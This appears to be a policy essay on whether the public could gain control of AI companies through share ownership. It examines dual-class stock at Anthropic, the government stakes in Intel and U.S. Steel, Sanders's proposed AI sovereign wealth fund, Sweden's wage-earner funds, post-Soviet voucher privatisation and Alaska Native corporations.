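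Shareholders vote on few of a company's decisions. At the chipmaker Intel's annual meeting in May 2026, they voted on eight items, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026). They elected 11 directors, approved the auditor and two employee share plans, cast an advisory vote on executives' pay and rejected three proposals from other shareholders. They did not vote on what chips Intel should make or who should be able to buy them. At an AI company, management would likewise decide whether to release a model.

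Shareholders can raise such questions themselves, but their proposals usually only advise the board. The most popular of the three proposals at Intel, which would have stopped one person from being both chair and chief executive, won 12% of the votes. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that support for shareholder proposals across American companies averaged 27.9% in 2026.

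Even this route may close. In September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, proposed to rescind the rule that makes companies put qualifying proposals on the ballot. The right to make a proposal would then depend on state law and on company bylaws, which boards can often change without asking shareholders, according to McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*. (He is campaigning against the change. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds its authority and that ending it would save companies about $39.6 million a year.)

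Ordinary shareholders don't choose all the directors at the two leading AI laboratories. At OpenAI, a non-profit has the sole power to appoint directors as long as it holds a special class of stock, according to the California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). At Anthropic, an independent trust elects a majority of the board.

The legal power to choose who runs a company can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had fired him then left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

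### Shares with votes and shares without

A company can issue several classes of stock and give each a different mix of income and votes. Founders often keep a class with ten votes a share and sell the public a class with one vote or none. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

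Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, separates the two rights almost completely. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Income | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
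| F | A company that the seven founders own | None | 50.1% of the total, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic through their Class A shares, but the single Class F share outvotes all the others on almost every shareholder decision, and issuing new stock can't dilute its vote. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Investors still paid for the income, and the company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

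A public fund that bought Class A shares would have the same weak position. Its votes could matter if most of the founders failed to agree, because the Class F share then follows the split of the Class A votes. Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund, the same percentage Altman has discussed giving to the public. The fund's shares are Class N, which have no votes.

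Shareholders may benefit from letting founders keep control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, whose figures on technology listings go back to 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with more than one class of shares returned roughly 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, and companies with a single class returned slightly less. Founder control may not be the cause, since investors are more willing to grant it to companies they already expect to do well. Still, a citizen who wanted only the dividend might reasonably prefer to leave the founders in charge.

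### What a 5% stake could decide

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 shares. The founders own 100, a public fund owns 50 and other investors own 850. Everyone votes, the founders vote together, and the side with more votes wins.

If every share has one vote, the fund can decide a close contest. When 375 of the other investors' votes go to the founders' side, the count is 475 to 475 before the fund votes, so the fund decides the result. It also decides the result whenever the founders get between 350 and 400 of the other investors' votes. Outside that range, one side wins whatever the fund does.

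If the founders hold 100 of a company's 1,000 shares and their shares carry ten votes each, they have 1,000 votes and everybody else, with one vote a share, has 900. The founders could outvote the fund even if every other investor joined it. With ten votes a share, founders need just over one-eleventh of the stock, about 9.1%, for a majority.

The founders would lose their majority if they sold half their shares and the buyers got one vote per share. The founders would then have 500 votes, the fund 50 and other investors 900. The fund could again decide a result, but only when between 75% and 81% of the other investors' votes went against the founders.

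| | Founders' votes | Fund's votes | Other investors' votes | The fund decides if the founders' side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote a share | 100 | 50 (5% of the total) | 850 | Between 350 and 400 of the others' votes |
| Founders have ten votes a share | 1,000 | 50 (2.6%) | 850 | Never |
| The same, after the founders sell half | 500 | 50 (3.4%) | 900 | Between 175 and 225 of the others' votes |

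Low turnout helps an owner who always votes. If half of the other investors' shares in the first company went unvoted, the fund would still decide the outcome within a range of 50 votes, but out of 425 instead of 850. A fund can also announce its votes in advance, as Norway's does, and hope that other investors follow. Without allies, though, a 5% stake decides only votes that are otherwise nearly tied, and it decides none if a single bloc holds a majority.

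### Why small owners rarely act together

The fund in the example casts its 50 votes as one owner. If millions of citizens held those shares themselves, most of the votes would probably go unused. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the problem in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). As ownership of large American companies spread among many small shareholders, hardly any held enough stock to challenge the managers, who came to control companies they didn't own.

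Any one owner would have little financial reason to take part. At OpenAI's November valuation, an equal part of a 5% stake would be worth about $180 to each American. If better directors made the company worth 1% more, each person would gain less than $2, whether or not she had voted. An hour spent reading about the candidates would be worth more to her than that. Organising other owners would take far more effort, and the organiser would gain no more than those who did nothing.

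People vote in elections even though a single vote is similarly unlikely to change the result, so habit and publicity must have some effect. Shareholder meetings have little of either. At Intel's, the owners of about 36% of the shares cast no vote on the directors. About 21% of the shares didn't take part, and brokers held another 15% for clients who gave no instructions.

Funds solve the coordination problem by taking the vote away from the individual. Someone who saves through an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, owns part of the fund, but the fund owns the shares and its manager normally decides how to vote them. This concentrates votes among the largest managers. Vanguard alone holds a stake in virtually every company listed in the United States, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025). A manager that size can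 pay staff to study thousands of ballots, which no saver with $5,000 in a fund would do.

### Passing the votes back

Some fund managers now let savers direct the votes attached to their part of a fund, an arrangement called pass-through voting. Randall reports that more than 900 American funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. At Vanguard, savers choose a general voting policy from a short list rather than voting on each director or proposal, and Vanguard applies that policy to their portion of the fund's shares.

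Participation is growing quickly from a low base. Vanguard (2026) counted 507,000 participating investors in September 2026, six times as many as in 2025. They held $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion in eligible funds, or just under 4%. Earlier in the year, Vanguard (2026) had put the number of eligible investors at about 22 million, so about 2.3% were taking part.

Convenience seems to increase participation. In October 2025, Vanguard (2025) expected participation to pass 10% among people who held the eligible funds directly with Vanguard instead of through another firm. A national fund with a simple app might get at least as much participation, especially if a vote at an AI company were in the news.

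More participation would not necessarily mean more opposition to management. Among investors who actively chose a voting policy in 2026, 38% of the money went to the policy that follows the company board's recommendations and 28% to Vanguard's own policy. These investors therefore deferred to the board or to Vanguard on two thirds of the money. A policy that emphasises environmental and social issues fell from 45% of selections in 2023, when the programme was a small pilot with fewer options, to 12% in 2026.

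How a public AI fund votes the shares of people who never respond could matter even more than how many people do. If Americans responded at Vanguard's rate of 2.3%, about 8 million of 350 million would give instructions. If the fund held 5% of a company and voted only those people's portion, they would direct about 0.1% of the company's votes. If it voted all its shares in the proportions they chose, they would direct the full 5%.

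That would preserve the fund's weight, but the 8 million might not resemble everybody else. Vanguard's investors under 30, for example, chose the environmental and social policy more than twice as often as those aged 62 to 80. A fund could correct for this by asking a random sample of citizens to study the question, though most owners would then have no vote.

### Intel: a tenth of the company, and a promise to follow the board

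The US government's stake in Intel shows how a contract can remove most of the influence that comes with a large shareholding. In August 2025, Intel agreed to issue the Commerce Department up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, in return for $8.9 billion from two CHIPS Act programmes from which Intel already expected money. Intel warned investors that the government might become its largest shareholder.

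The department promised to vote for every director and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and against any that it doesn't. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the department may vote as it likes on any action that would break the agreement, seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government, or seriously hinder Intel in keeping its side of the deal. It also need not cast a vote that would be unlawful. Intel announced at the time that the stake came with no board seat and no special right to information.

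This arrangement strengthens the board. If 9.9% of the votes always go to management and everyone votes, opponents need 55.5% of the remaining votes to win instead of 50%. Intel told its shareholders that the agreement would reduce their influence.

Even without the promise, the government probably would not have had much power at the May 2026 meeting. Management won the closest vote, on one of the employee share plans, by 2.2 billion votes. Moving all 433.3 million government shares from one side to the other would have changed that margin by 867 million.

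The agreement gives the government a stronger means of influence that doesn't depend on votes. For five years, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that manufactures chips, falls below 51%. Intel's shares were worth about $100 each in July 2026. At that price, the government would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $24 billion, and Intel's other owners would bear the loss. Intel's directors therefore have a strong reason to keep the foundry.

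### U.S. Steel: one share and a list of vetoes

The U.S. government has a great deal of control over U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan, but President Trump reopened the case and approved the sale on condition that the government receive a "golden share", a single share with special powers. Nippon Steel completed the purchase in June 2025. According to the law firm Cravath, the golden share pays the government no income and can't be sold or transferred.

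U.S. Steel's charter lists nearly a dozen things the company may not do without the consent of the president or someone he designates. These include closing or idling plants, changing the company's name or headquarters, and cutting the investment Nippon had promised, according to The Republic's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*. The Spokesman-Review reported that Nippon wanted this veto power to expire after perhaps three or four years, but American officials insisted on keeping it forever. The government can also appoint one director.

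The administration used its veto within months of getting it. In September 2025, U.S. Steel announced that it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, putting 800 jobs at risk. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that the administration refused consent and the company backed down. An ordinary shareholder would have needed a majority of the votes to replace the board, and even then the new directors might have closed the plant.

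| | Intel | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Government's holding | Up to 433.3 million shares, 9.9% of the company | One share |
| Income | Dividends and sale proceeds | None |
| Directors | None | One |
| Say over decisions | Must vote with the board, with a few exceptions | Veto over nearly a dozen actions |
| Right to sell | After one year, through broad public offerings | None |

Contracts rather than the size of the stake determined control in these two cases, and the government's bargaining position shaped the contracts. Nippon needed permission for the takeover because American law lets the president block a foreign purchase that threatens national security, and courts can't review his finding that a threat exists. No foreign buyer is waiting for permission to take over OpenAI or Anthropic, so the government would need the company's agreement, some other source of leverage or a new law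 to get a golden share in either.

Such a share could suit AI better than a small block of votes, because it can carry a veto over the specific decisions that matter. For example, the charter might require the holder's consent to release a model that had failed an agreed safety test. The government could hold this share alongside income shares, so that citizens also received a dividend. But a veto is mainly a power to stop things, and would not let the public choose what the company researched or whom it served first.

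Who held the share would also matter. In a November 2025 letter to U.S. Steel, Trump (2025) wrote that he himself held the golden share. He delegated its vetoes to one Commerce Department official and appointed another as the government's director. Under later presidents, federal agencies will hold the powers. The workers in Granite City kept their jobs because the administration wanted the plant open, and they would have had no vote if it had decided otherwise.

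Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, favour public stakes but complain that the administration has announced deals with more than two dozen companies with little or no public debate. If a 5% donation from the AI companies followed the Intel model, it would pay citizens and support management. To gain real influence through votes alone, the public would need a far larger holding, such as the half-share with votes and board seats that Sanders proposes.

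## What would a half-share held by the public change?

With half the votes in an AI company, the public could block a merger or a change to the charter. If the other shares were scattered among many small owners, the public could usually choose the directors too. Senator Sanders proposed such a half-share in the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June 2026. Under the bill, an independent commission would hold the shares in a public fund and vote them.

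### Which companies would pay, and how

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 operations to train, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improved. A bank that only used AI would owe nothing, but the definition of robotics is loose enough that it might include a self-steering tractor.

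Companies would pay the tax in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. An investor with ten shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10% to 5%. The requirement would apply to every class of stock, even if the company's charter did not allow it to issue more. If the company handed over too few shares, the penalty would raise the rate to 60%. The company in the example would then owe 150 shares, which would give the public a majority.

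A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business. The new AI company could not invest in, lend to or share a director with a company outside AI. It also could not have an owner in another line of business, so Amazon and Google would apparently have to give up their stakes in Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) casts doubt on whether large technology companies can cleanly separate AI from their other business, and compares the task to telling online from offline business in 1998. The deadline is also very short. The telephone company AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982.

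The law would probably stop most companies from avoiding the tax by moving their headquarters on paper. If a foreign company bought an American AI company and the old shareholders ended up with more than half of the buyer, the law would treat the buyer as American. The same would apply if managers still ran the business mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income remained there. A buyer with substantial business in its own country would be exempt. The rules would not stop engineers from founding new companies abroad. Critics quoted by The Center Square still predict that existing companies would leave and that those that stayed would fall behind foreign rivals.

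### What half the votes could decide

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. But the bill sets no number of seats. It directs the commission to win as many seats as its shares allow, and that number would depend on how many other owners voted.

Suppose a company has 2,000 shares with one vote each, and the public owns 1,000 of them. If every private owner votes against the public's candidates, the result is a tie. But director elections normally count only the votes cast, and many shareholders never vote. If a third of the private shares went unvoted, about the same proportion as at Intel, the public would win by 1,000 to 667 and could fill the whole board. Mergers and charter changes usually need a majority of all the shares, so the public could block them on its own but would need one private vote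 to pass them.

The two leading laboratories are different because OpenAI's non-profit and Anthropic's trust always vote. The bill would give the public half of the special classes of stock they use to choose directors. If the commission and the non-profit disagreed about a candidate, the vote would tie. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors stay in office until they are replaced, so a tie would favour the existing board. A court can appoint a custodian if the deadlock lasts. Anthropic's founders would also have to share the class of stock that now gives them a majority, and the bill does not explain how two holders would divide votes that belong to a single share. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a campaign policy paper, proposes "50%+1 of board", which would avoid ties.

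Sanders told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. If the public's directors held half the board's seats, they could do that whenever management needed board approval, because a tied motion fails. They could turn down a takeover, a new chief executive or the budget for a data centre. But a tie would also defeat their own motions to dismiss the current chief executive, require the board's consent for every new model, or stop the release of a dangerous model that management had not put to the board.

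Sanders also said that the public's representatives could try to stop decisions that would destroy many jobs. But the AI companies' customers make most of those decisions. For example, if an insurer replaced its claims staff with AI, the fund would own no part of the insurer, so the fund's directors could only press the AI company not to sell to it.

Those directors would have unusual freedom. The bill gives them five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could pursue these at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it. At Intel, by contrast, the government has promised to vote with the board.

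One clause could limit the fund's value for safety by barring the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave in the market. A laboratory that holds back a risky model on its own may lose customers to its rivals. An owner with half the votes at every laboratory would be well placed to make them all hold back together, but that might well count as illegal coordination. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes him as wanting people to be able to slow AI down, but this clause could stop the commission from doing so across the industry. American Action Forum, by contrast, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when the public's directors have the same goals at every company. An exception for safety measures would help, but it would need careful wording to keep companies from using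 it to fix prices.

### The tax proposal behind the bill

Law professors Sarah Polcz and Jeremy Bearer-Friend designed the tax the bill draws on. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), they call it the first AI tax in history and note that Sanders took up their framework.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, argue that owners can influence a company in ways that a tax collector or a regulator cannot. Suppose a company is about to sell a hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men. A profit tax would give the public part of the proceeds, and a regulator might learn of the problem only after employers had used the model. A director could ask for the test results before the sale and press for changes. Such discrimination is one of the main harms Bearer-Friend and Polcz want public owners to reduce.

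They also have revenue reasons for a tax in shares. It collects something of value before a company makes a profit, and it reaches foreign investors. The United States could not easily tax a Saudi state fund on its wealth, but new shares would dilute that fund's holding along with everyone else's.

The professors considered several kinds of shares. A company could hand over the classes it had already issued. This is simple, but it would give the public less control at some companies than at others. Or a law could create a new class with the same terms everywhere, such as a set number of board seats. The bill uses the existing classes. A new class would have avoided the possible deadlocks at OpenAI and Anthropic.

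Unlike the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz's article does not call for a controlling stake, and this is the most important difference between the two. They write that the best rate would give the public enough influence and income while driving away as little investment as possible, but they leave the number to politicians. After Sanders chose half, they defended his bill in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They expect the voluntary stakes that Trump and Altman have discussed to carry no votes, or to be only contracts for a share of revenue, which a later administration could cancel without asking the public.

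That is a good argument for voting shares, but it does not show that the public needs half of them. A law could give the public a 10% stake, two directors and full access to information.

### A tax or a seizure?

In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the public has no prior claim to these companies. He points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil and other resources that their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. His reply has some force for a company that trains language models, but much less for a chipmaker or a builder of data centres, which would also lose half its shares even though it did not copy those works.

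The legal question is whether the levy is a tax or a taking, because the government must pay a fair price for property it takes but not for taxes it collects. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to sue, and rely partly on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. To tell a tax from a taking, courts may ask whether the property is fungible, meaning that any unit is as good as another. They think publicly traded shares should qualify, though no court has tested this. OpenAI's unlisted shares are a harder case. Anthropic's single founder share is harder still because there is no other unit like it, so the shares that carry the most control would be the hardest to collect.

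The professors add that shareholders would keep the shares they already have. A court might accept that distinction, but someone with $1,000 of stock would be left with about $500 whether the government took half her shares or doubled the total number of shares.

Another constitutional rule requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. The bill calls its levy an excise tax on AI activity, and the rule does not apply to excise taxes. If judges decided that the levy was really a property tax, California, with about 12% of the population, would have to supply about 12% of the revenue, even though many of the leading AI companies are there. The professors concede that the levy would probably look like a property tax in its economic effect, but note that the rule's scope is far from certain.

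Axios makes the more practical objection that the tax would dilute the retirement savings of the people it is meant to help. It would, but most people would lose little. If the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of AI shares, as they do of shares in general, the other nine tenths would lose at most $490 billion of the $7 trillion, or about $1,600 each. In return, they could each receive up to $1,000 a year. A retired engineer with a large pension fund might still lose more than she gained.

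The payments are less certain than the loss, because under the bill the fund cannot be forced to sell shares to cover them. Keeping the shares would protect the public's votes but could leave the payments dependent on dividends.

### The cost of raising money

The professors accept that their tax would reduce investment and that public directors might delay some products, but they expect AI to be lucrative enough to attract money anyway. That expectation was more plausible for a minority stake than for half the company.

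The tax is also less of a one-time levy than its supporters suggest, because whenever a company issued more shares, to raise money or pay its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the public owns half, and the company sells new shares for $10 billion. If the new investors pay a fair price, the public's stake would rise from $50 billion to $55 billion, and the existing private shareholders' stake would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion.

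| Value of holdings | Before the sale | After the sale | If the $10 billion creates $20 billion of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing private owners | $50 billion | $45 billion | $50 billion |
| New investors | None | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Public fund | $50 billion | $55 billion | $60 billion |
| Whole company | $100 billion | $110 billion | $120 billion |

The sale moves $5 billion from the existing private owners to the public. Those owners would break even only if the company turned each new dollar into two, so they would oppose many worthwhile projects.

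A company could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting its profits. That would suit Microsoft, which has large profits, better than OpenAI, which has relied on selling shares. Heavy borrowing would also make a young company more likely to fail. Congress could drop the matching rule, but the public's half would then shrink with every sale of shares.

Slower investment would partly suit Sanders, who wants the public to be able to restrain AI. But making capital more expensive is a crude way to do that. Higher financing costs would hold back a cancer-screening model as much as a system for replacing office workers, and would do nothing to slow AI labs in China.

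### Who would direct the companies?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that a government with direct ownership would use AI against its opponents. In a post quoted by Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, he warned that the government could rewrite history, spy on Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the state would have a reason never to let the companies fail. The American Action Forum expects private directors to change their votes for fear of retribution, and suppliers to win contracts through their connections at the White House.

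Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the companies are already exposed to political orders, as Anthropic found when it had to take Fable 5 offline in June. They argue that a law with fixed rules would be more predictable. It might be, but the bill leaves the government's existing powers in place and adds shares to them. Influence inside a boardroom is also harder to see than an order that cuts off every customer. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, but its yearly report on what its directors had done could omit confidential business information. The public might therefore never learn that an official had quietly asked for a chatbot to treat the president more favorably.

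Under the present arrangement, a founder who controls most of the votes could also tilt a model towards his own politics, and neither shareholders nor voters could remove him for it. A half-share would give the president and the founder each a way to resist the other, but it would offer little protection if they wanted the same thing.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

The Senate referred the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. By mid-August, Sanders was still its only sponsor and the Senate had taken no further action. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A new version would need either the signature of Trump, who prefers voluntary stakes, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

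A similar plan in Sweden started with far more support. LO, the country's main trade union confederation, bargained for equal pay for equal work across companies, so workers at the most profitable ones accepted less than their employers could afford. The extra profit went to shareholders. Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, wanted to recover it without taking cash out of the companies, so in 1976 he proposed that larger companies issue new shares each year, worth 20% of their profits, to union-run funds.

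The funds would have gained control gradually. If a company's yearly profit is a fraction *r* of its value, the new shares are worth 0.2*r* of that value each year, and the funds own half after

years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + 0.2*r*)

At a profit rate of 10%, the funds would take 35 years to own half of a company, which was Meidner's estimate. At 20%, they would take about 18 years, so the most profitable companies would have changed hands first.

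LO's congress adopted the plan in June 1976. That September, the Social Democrats, the party allied with LO, lost the election after four decades in government, although nuclear power probably hurt them at least as much as the plan did. Employers campaigned against the funds for years, and about 75,000 people marched in protest in Stockholm in October 1983. The Social Democrats, by then back in power, passed a much weaker law that December. The finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, was there to defend the funds, but a photographer caught him writing a rude verse about them during the debate.

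The law created five regional funds in 1984. They bought shares on the market with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, so even together they could not have reached a majority. New money stopped in 1990, when they owned a few percent of the stock market. A centre-right government under Carl Bildt took office in 1991 and abolished them, and much of the money went to research foundations.

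| | How the public or workers get shares | Time to reach half | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meidner's plan, 1976 | New shares worth 20% of profits each year | About 35 years at a 10% profit rate | Unions and the funds they run |
| Swedish law, 1984 | Purchases on the market | Never | Fund boards and local unions |
| Altman's plan, 2021 | New shares worth 2.5% of the company each year | About 28 years, if nobody sells | Not specified |
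| Sanders's bill, 2026 | As many new shares as already exist | 90 days after enactment | A public commission |

On paper, Altman's tax would have transferred ownership faster than Meidner's plan for wage-earner funds, which brought crowds onto the streets of Stockholm. The tax provoked much less alarm, perhaps partly because it would have given the shares to individuals who could sell them. Meidner's opponents objected above all to who would run the companies. The Social Democrats gave up majority control to save the funds, but this did not win over their opponents.

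The slow transfer also gave those opponents time. Sweden then held elections every three years, so Meidner's plan would have had to survive about a dozen elections before the funds controlled a typical company. Sanders's transfer would be over within months. It would still be reversible, and cancelling the public's shares would return about $7 trillion to private owners, who could afford to lobby heavily for the cancellation.

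Sweden's experience is an imperfect guide for other reasons. Meidner's plan applied to most of the economy and gave power to unions, to which most Swedish workers already belonged. Sanders's bill covers one industry that many Americans distrust and gives the votes to a federal commission. The Swedish funds also sent their returns to the pension system, so nobody lost a yearly payment when the funds closed. Americans who had begun to receive $1,000 a year would probably fight to keep it, but they might not fight to keep the votes. A later Congress could exchange the fund's shares for non-voting ones without reducing anybody's payment.

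## What happens if people can sell their shares?

People who are short of money are usually the first to sell an asset, so shares may not stay widely owned for long if everyone can sell them. Banning sales would keep the shares with their owners, but make them worth less to someone who has to pay the rent this month. Any plan that gives shares directly to people, as Altman's did in 2021, has to choose between these two problems. Sanders's bill avoids the choice by keeping the shares in a public fund.

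Suppose a cleaner owns $2,000 of AI shares that return 7% a year and owes $2,000 on a credit card that charges 22%. The shares earn her $140 a year and the debt costs her $440, so selling the shares to pay off the card would leave her $300 a year better off. Her vote would give her little reason to keep them. But if half the public sold for equally good reasons and one investor bought all their shares, that investor would have half of the public's votes. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would cost the cleaner $300 a year. It would also have to stop her from pledging the shares for a loan, or a lender could take them when she missed a payment.

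Selling would be riskier in an economy that paid little for human work. Today, someone who sells her shares at 25 can save again from her salary. Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation, a family that spent its capital could hardly ever recover.

Compute is easier to sell safely than shares, because a person who sells this year's tokens still gets next year's. The danger comes from selling future years in advance. A broker might offer $20,000 for the next 20 years of somebody's tokens, and the people who accepted would mostly be those short of money. Altman's 2021 proposal to ban the sale of future distributions would be worth applying to compute.

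A ban on all resale would waste a lot of compute, because computing time is lost if nobody uses it, whereas an unsold share keeps paying dividends. Someone who uses 50 million of her billion tokens could sell the other 950 million for $9,500 at the frontier price used earlier, but under a ban they would be worth nothing. Yet if almost everybody sold, the tokens would end up with the companies that would have bought them anyway, and universal basic compute would in effect be a cash payment.

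### Vouchers in Czechoslovakia and Russia

Governments have handed out shares on this scale before. In 1992 Czechoslovakia let each adult buy a book of 1,000 voucher points for 1,000 crowns, a little under a third of the average monthly wage. *Using vouchers to privatize an economy* (Svejnar and Singer, 1994) describes how people used the points to bid for shares in 1,491 state companies over five rounds. About 8.57 million people took part, and each received on average a claim on assets with a book value of 35,000 crowns.

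Kočenda (1999) writes in *Residual State Property in the Czech Republic* that interest in voucher privatization was low until several private investment funds advertised a guaranteed return of 1,000% in one year. He considers the guarantee less extravagant than it sounds, because a fund that promised a member 10,000 crowns could expect to collect assets with a book value of 35,000. People placed 72% of all points with funds, and the 13 largest funds received 56% of those, or about 40% of all points.

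Some people sold their voucher books outright. *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds* describes a television documentary about an organisation in a small town that bought them, mainly from Roma, for 350 crowns each. The Czech privatisation minister, Tomáš Ježek, responded by calling for a law banning trade in the resulting shares for several years.

Citizens lost more control by handing their points to funds than through these sales. A member kept a claim on the fund's value, but the fund held the shares. The largest fund belonged to the state savings bank, and the state also kept large stakes in other financial institutions that had founded funds. Kočenda found that in 1998 the state still held shares in 369 companies and could influence 76% of their assets.

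Chains of ownership made this influence hard to see. In an example Kočenda gives, company B owns 40% of company A and 60% of company C, which owns the rest of A. B can therefore control all the votes in A while looking like a minority owner.

The vouchers were a fair success as an income scheme but largely failed to spread control. Most participants did well financially, with an average net gain of tens of thousands of crowns, according to Radio Prague International's *Thirty years later, was voucher privatisation a good decision?* But a court later convicted the founder of Harvard Capital and Consulting, one of the largest fund groups, of fraud.

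Russians could sell their privatization vouchers from the start. The Christian Science Monitor's *Quiet Start for Russia's Privatization* reported that nearly 150 million people were each due to receive a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles, then about $40. Near the end of the scheme, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* reported a poll in which 30% of Russians said they had sold their vouchers for cash, 46% said they had invested them, 12% had given them away, and 12% had done nothing with them.

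The price sellers got depended heavily on when they needed the money. The Moscow Times' *The Voucher* reports that a voucher's price nearly reached 50,000 rubles on 25 March 1994 and had fallen to 20,000 by 1 June. A week later, it rose by nearly 16,000 rubles in one day after Moscow's mayor softened his opposition to vouchers.

Even if nobody had sold, voucher holders would seldom have controlled the companies, because workers and managers could buy a majority stake first. According to the World Bank, a company's staff could vote to buy 51% of its ordinary shares at 1.7 times their July 1992 book value, in a year when inflation exceeded 1,000%. The government had set aside 35% of the shares for vouchers.

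Pooling vouchers in funds didn't help much either. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, Russian funds collected 23.2% of the vouchers but ended up with only 5.7% of the ownership because they had to bid at open auctions, where shares cost far more than insiders had paid. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 of these funds in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* and found that they had very poor access to information and could rarely get managers replaced.

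Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they conclude that it is likely to lead to massive self-dealing, in which the people who control a company enrich themselves at its expense, unless a country already has good ways to prevent it. American courts and regulators are much better at preventing self-dealing than Russia's were in 1992. But a ban on selling shares would have done little for Russian voucher holders, and would do little for citizens who held Anthropic's Class A shares, because in both cases somebody else already had the majority.

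### The Alaska Native corporations

Alaska Natives have held voting shares that they cannot sell for more than 50 years. In 1971 the US government settled their land claims with nearly $1 billion and over 44 million acres. The money and land went to new corporations, and each Alaska Native then alive could become a shareholder. (The corporations are separate from the state's oil fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund.)

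The original law banned sales for 20 years. It also assured shareholders that they could sell for fair value once the ban ended in 1991, according to a document in the Reagan Library. As that date approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations, and with them the land.

Congress changed the rule in amendments passed in 1987. It found that Natives disagreed about whether the corporations suited village life, and that each corporation's shareholders should decide when to allow sales. The ban now continues until they vote to end it. Under the rules published by Justia, ending it takes a majority of the corporation's total voting power, and a corporation may require up to two thirds. Shareholders who don't vote therefore help to keep the ban. If owners of 60% of the votes took part, more than 83% of those votes would have to favour ending it to reach even a simple majority.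 A board that wants to end the ban can ask shareholders only once every five years, according to PolicyRisk's *Duration of alienability restrictions*.

No Alaska Native corporation has opened its shares to general sale. Owners can leave them to heirs or give them to close relatives. A non-Native widower who inherits his wife's shares generally receives the same benefits as other holders but cannot vote, according to Alaska Business' *Alaska Native Special Section*. If the shares later pass to a Native or a descendant of one, the voting rights return, according to the Social Security Administration's text of *P.L. 92–203* (1971). Even if a corporation issues stock that can be sold, the law can deny non-Native buyers the vote, according to GovInfo.

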